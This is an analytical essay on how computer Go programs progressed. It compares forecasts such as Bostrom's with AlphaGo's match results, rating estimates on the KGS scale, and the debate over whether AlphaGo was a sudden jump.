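The best-known forecast based on this trend comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The first chapter has a table of game-playing programs, and its entry for Go (p. 16) gives Zen's rank as 6 dan in fast games as of 2012 and puts the recent progress of Go programs at one dan a year. At that pace, Bostrom writes, "they might beat the human world champion in about a decade".

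Bostrom did not show how he got a forecast of a decade from a rank of 6 dan. One dan a year for ten years would add ten ranks, but on Wedd's scale the best professionals are only three ranks above 6 dan. Ten years makes sense if each of the nine professional grades counts as a full dan, which gives one step to 7 dan and nine more to professional 9 dan. But professional grades are much closer together than that. With Wedd's conversion, the same rate would have predicted 9 dan in about 2015, so the forecast could be too late even if the rate was right.

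In 2011 Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years. The prediction was only about a year early, but progress was not steady. The public programs stalled for nearly four years before AlphaGo arrived.

### AlphaGo's results and its Elo scale

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result the following January. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. All were even games.

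Silver and colleagues described two versions of AlphaGo. One ran on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. The distributed version, which played Fan Hui, used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. (Wedd's match list gives 48 GPUs, which appears to be a mistake.) The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi when it gave them four handicap stones.

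Their chart, which equates 230 Elo points with about one KGS dan, places professional 1 dan above amateur 9 dan. A player in the forum thread *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock* called this a mistake. Wedd's scale supports the objection, since it places professional 1 dan between amateur 6 and 7 dan. Putting all the professional grades above 9 dan makes AlphaGo's improvement look larger in ranks than it was, but does not affect the Elo ratings, which are calculated from games.

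AlphaGo never played publicly on KGS, so its rank there has to be estimated. The four-stone games and the other programs' KGS ranks put the single-machine version at 9 to 11 on the number line. Uberdude doubted that such games could measure strength, because bots may handle handicaps badly, and he would have preferred to see AlphaGo give four stones to Fan Hui. The games against people give a different answer:

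| Evidence | Date | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Four-stone games against other programs | Announced January 2016 | 9 to 11 |
| Eight wins in ten games against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 7.7 |
| Four wins in five games against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 10.1 |

The Fan Hui figure includes five informal games with less time, two of which he won. It uses Wedd's value of 6⅔ for a professional 2 dan, and its 95% range is 6.5 to 8.9. The figure for the Lee match is 10.1, with a range of 8.4 to 11.8. It is probably too low, because Lee was stronger than a typical 9 dan professional. AlphaGo improved between the matches, but the gap also fits the finding that games between programs exaggerate gains.

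### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought such a result was at least a decade away. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) similarly says that programs had stagnated around strong amateur level for years and that experts expected it to take at least ten more to reach grandmaster play. According to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), most Go researchers outside DeepMind did not expect a champion-level program soon.

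Miles Brundage, who studied AI forecasting and policy, disputed this picture in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), on the eve of the Lee match. He knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go. He cited Coulom, who had expected a longer wait, but also Michael Bowling, a computer poker specialist, who had predicted in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Brundage thought AlphaGo's success came perhaps a few years earlier than reported performance suggested. He argued that a fair comparison must also allow for AlphaGo's hardware, its training data from KGS games and its team of 15 to 20 people; most of its rivals had one or two developers.

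His strongest argument was about hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo in DeepMind's tests used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, while the largest earlier cluster he found had only about 36 CPUs. AlphaGo's rating ranged from about 2,200 for the smallest version to well over 3,000 for the largest. The smallest version, which used a single GPU, was rated only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. DarkForest, a program by two Facebook researchers, had also gained two or three dan in a few months by using neural networks, so the new method was already working in a program other than AlphaGo.

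However, the old programs could not have matched AlphaGo by using the same machines. Going from 36 CPUs to 1,202 is five doublings. Even if each doubling added 100 Elo points, the total gain would be only 2.2 ranks, and on a cluster it would probably be less than one. A 6 dan program would have become a 7 or 8 dan. Most of AlphaGo's extra computing power was in its GPUs, and a conventional Monte Carlo program could make little use of them. The neural networks made that hardware useful, so the gain can't be divided neatly between hardware and networks.

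AlphaGo can be seen as either a jump or ordinary progress, depending on which years of the KGS record are the baseline, a point both sides tend to leave out. Zen reached 6 dan in March 2012. If bots had kept gaining one rank a year, the pace of 2009 to 2012, the best would have reached 9.6 dan in October 2015 and 10.0 dan in March 2016, and the latter is almost exactly AlphaGo's estimated rank from the Lee match. But the best public bot was still at 6 dan in October 2015, so the trend over the previous three and a half years was flat, and AlphaGo was far above it.

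The claim of a sudden jump is stronger for the leading team than for the field as a whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (MIRI, 2017) stressed how fast the gains came and that a single laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else. But FineArt and DeepZenGo beat Ichiriki without a handicap in March 2017, only a year after the Lee match. Other teams had reached professional level by then, although AlphaGo had moved further ahead.

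Over a longer period, AlphaGo stands out less. In her timeline for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, Grace dated beginner-level programs to before 1987 and superhuman play to 2017. She chose 2017 because a new AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, so it would probably beat him more than half the time even if the earlier version had been lucky. KGS's scale has 38 ranks between 30 kyu and 9 dan. Climbing them in at least 30 years means an average of no more than 1.3 ranks a year, and a jump of three or four ranks at the end changes that average by only about a tenth. But the strengths at the start of this period are guesses, so the timeline cannot show whether progress was smooth.

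### The end of the scale

By August 2016 the account Zen19K, running on a server with four GPUs, had reached 8 dan. In the thread *Zen19K 8d*, yoyoma hoped to see the first bot reach 9 dan, the highest rank KGS displays, soon.

The underlying rating can go higher, but only if the bot has suitable opponents. When Zen19X reached 7 dan in January 2016, it was the 45th-ranked player on the server, and professionals' accounts could not play ranked games. A bot four ranks above its opponents wins 99.5% of even games. Measuring its rating to a standard error of a quarter of a rank would take about 1,700 such games, compared with 38 against equal opponents. Handicap stones make the games closer, but the rating then depends on how much each stone is worth.

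Elo points cannot simply replace the missing ranks either. A player in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* explained that one extra stone affects the chance of winning more as players get stronger. Between perfect players it would decide every game, so no fixed number of Elo points equals a stone among the strongest players.

yoyoma tried to place Zen19K by its results against professionals, using their ratings on goratings.org, a list of professional players. He warned that Zen's fast time limits favoured the bot, that Western professionals were probably overrated because they rarely met the others, and that people might not be playing seriously. One strong opponent, who had taken two stones from Zen, had opened on the 2-2 points, a poor choice that nearly gave the handicap back.

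KGS was not necessary for the strongest programs by then, because they could play professionals and one another directly. Only two entered the slow KGS tournament of September 2017. In December, 18 programs entered the AI Ryusei tournament in Tokyo, according to computer-go.info, and FineArt won.
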